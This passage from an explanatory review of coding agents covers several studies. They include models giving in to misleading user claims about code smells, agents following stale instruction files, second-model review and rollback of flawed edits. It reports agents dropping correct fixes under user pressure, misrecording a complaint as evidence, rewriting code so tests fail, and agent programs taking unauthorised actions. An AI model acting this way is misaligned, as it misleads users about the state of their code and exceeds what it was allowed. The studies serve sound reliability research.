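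A record can also preserve a user's mistake. In one session, the agent had met all six goals and kept its code after a vague complaint. Its next record listed the complaint as evidence that the code needed revision, which made the user's mistake look like something the agent had established. When the user complained again, the agent rewrote the module and lost five of the six goals.

### Evidence before a verdict

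In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) prompted two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to look for evidence in the code before judging it. They tested the models on 700 samples, 175 for each of four kinds of code smell. About 18% of the samples had the smell in question.

Three misleading messages told the model that the code was clean and that it should answer "none". In one, the user said an analysis tool had already found no problems. The evidence-guided prompt labels the user's statement an unverified claim, gives the model a checklist of signs, and specifies how many signs justify each verdict.

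The misleading messages changed between 38% and 73% of the models' verdicts, compared with a neutral prompt. With the evidence-guided prompt, the range was 12.5% to 46%. Models agreed with the user 78.5% to 100% of the time without it, and 21% to 69% of the time with it. Qwen found 3% of oversized classes when told about the analysis tool, and 56% with the evidence-guided prompt.

These figures exaggerate how badly the messages misled the models, because the user's claim that the code had no smell was true of most samples. Fahad and colleagues define "false alignment" as incorrect agreement divided by all misleading prompts. By that definition, the rate can't exceed the share of samples with a smell, so their figures of up to 100% must also count correct agreement. For one smell, Qwen answered "none" on all 175 samples and changed its verdict on 127 of them. The full dataset has only 42 samples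 with that smell, so at least 85 of the changes corrected a false alarm.

The recall figures avoid this problem because they count only code that has the smell. They show that the new prompt helped in most cases, but not which part of it helped. Besides asking for evidence first, the prompt removes the user's demand for a particular answer, warns the model about the claim and supplies a rule for the verdict. The output format places the verdict before the explanation, so a model that skipped the written checklist would have answered before explaining. Testing the warning and the checklist separately, with both true and false claims, would show whether the reasoning matters.

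### Telling the agent which source to believe

A simple rule had a much larger effect in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Coding agents read a project's file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and these files often go out of date. Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. They had Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each project.

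The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. This is better evidence that an agent can notice a conflict and still follow the wrong instruction than the July 2026 probe or the keyword detector in the refactoring study, because a second model read the actual replies without knowing which condition they came from. However, the replies came after the edits, so they don't prove that Claude Code had recognised every conflict before it wrote the code.

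Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those, the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and tests passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4%. Xu and Wu didn't vary reasoning effort, so the agents improved without a higher setting. The earlier problem, at least for Claude Code, was the lack of a rule for acting on the conflict.

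The rule worked because the code was always the right source in these projects. If a team had just adopted a new convention and updated the file first, the same rule would make agents keep the old convention. In code repair, it could make them keep the bug. A comparable rule for repair would put the specification and test results above the reviewer's diagnosis, and would need testing with both correct and wrong diagnoses.

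### Separate judges and second models

Jaiswal and colleagues asked for a verdict on each instruction in a separate call, but they didn't use the verdict to block edits. Blocking edits this way is an obvious remedy, but the closest test concerns a model's own explanations instead of a user's. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) make several altered versions of a buggy program, some with the same bug and some with a different one. They ask the model to explain how to fix each version, then ask it whether each explanation also applies to the original program. They flag the original explanation as wrong if the answers contradict one another.

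On 1,756 explanations, the method found 64% of the wrong ones, and 92% of those it flagged were wrong. These figures and the paper's correlation score of 0.39 imply that roughly three quarters of the explanations were wrong. Flagging every one would therefore have been right about 75% of the time, which makes the 92% less impressive. The method also misses errors that a model defends consistently.

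A different model might catch errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. When the model that wrote the pieces reviewed them once in a fresh session and another model reviewed them once, the two found 56.7% of the errors. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But combining the two models wasn't significantly better than using the strongest outside model twice, so the gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer. A small outside model did no better than the original. None of the reviewers had been given a wrong diagnosis.

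Second opinions can also introduce new wrong instructions. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that detailed model-written bug reports sometimes gave the wrong cause and that repairs based on them were unreliable. Measurements are safer to rely on when they are available. In *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which concerns statistical programs, the repair success rate was 13 percentage points lower with feedback from a model that reviewed the code than with feedback that measured how the program failed to fit its data.

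### Going back to an earlier version

A developer can also restore an earlier version of the code before asking for another repair. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) compared two ways of repairing 42 agent programs that had begun to take unauthorised actions. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the model edited the current code, compared with one when it edited the original. The original code in that experiment was correct, but in code repair the original still contains the first bug.

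Resuming a failed coding run partway through can work better than restarting it from the beginning. In *PAUSE* (2026), resuming runs just after the agent had investigated the problem, but before its first edit to the source code, recovered 56 of 161 tasks. Resuming after 20% of the recorded actions recovered 43, and after 90% recovered 50. The small gap between 56 and 50 suggests that many runs were still repairable at a late stage, even though the agent had usually begun editing by then.

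*AgentRewind* (2026) reports larger gains, between 15.8 and 25.6 points, when three agent programs running GPT-5.4 went back to a checkpoint instead of continuing. In one example, the agent had repaired a library correctly and then damaged some test files by running a script with the wrong setting. Going back to just before the script ran restored the files and kept the repair, which starting over would have discarded.

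Tests can help an agent choose which edits to keep. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined five runs in which an agent had written exactly the right fix and later lost it, and found that saving each edit that passed the tests would have recovered all five fixes. After a wrong instruction, the agent must also discard the instruction, not only the edit. If the reviewer's message is still in the conversation, the agent could restore `second_largest` and then change the index to -3 again.
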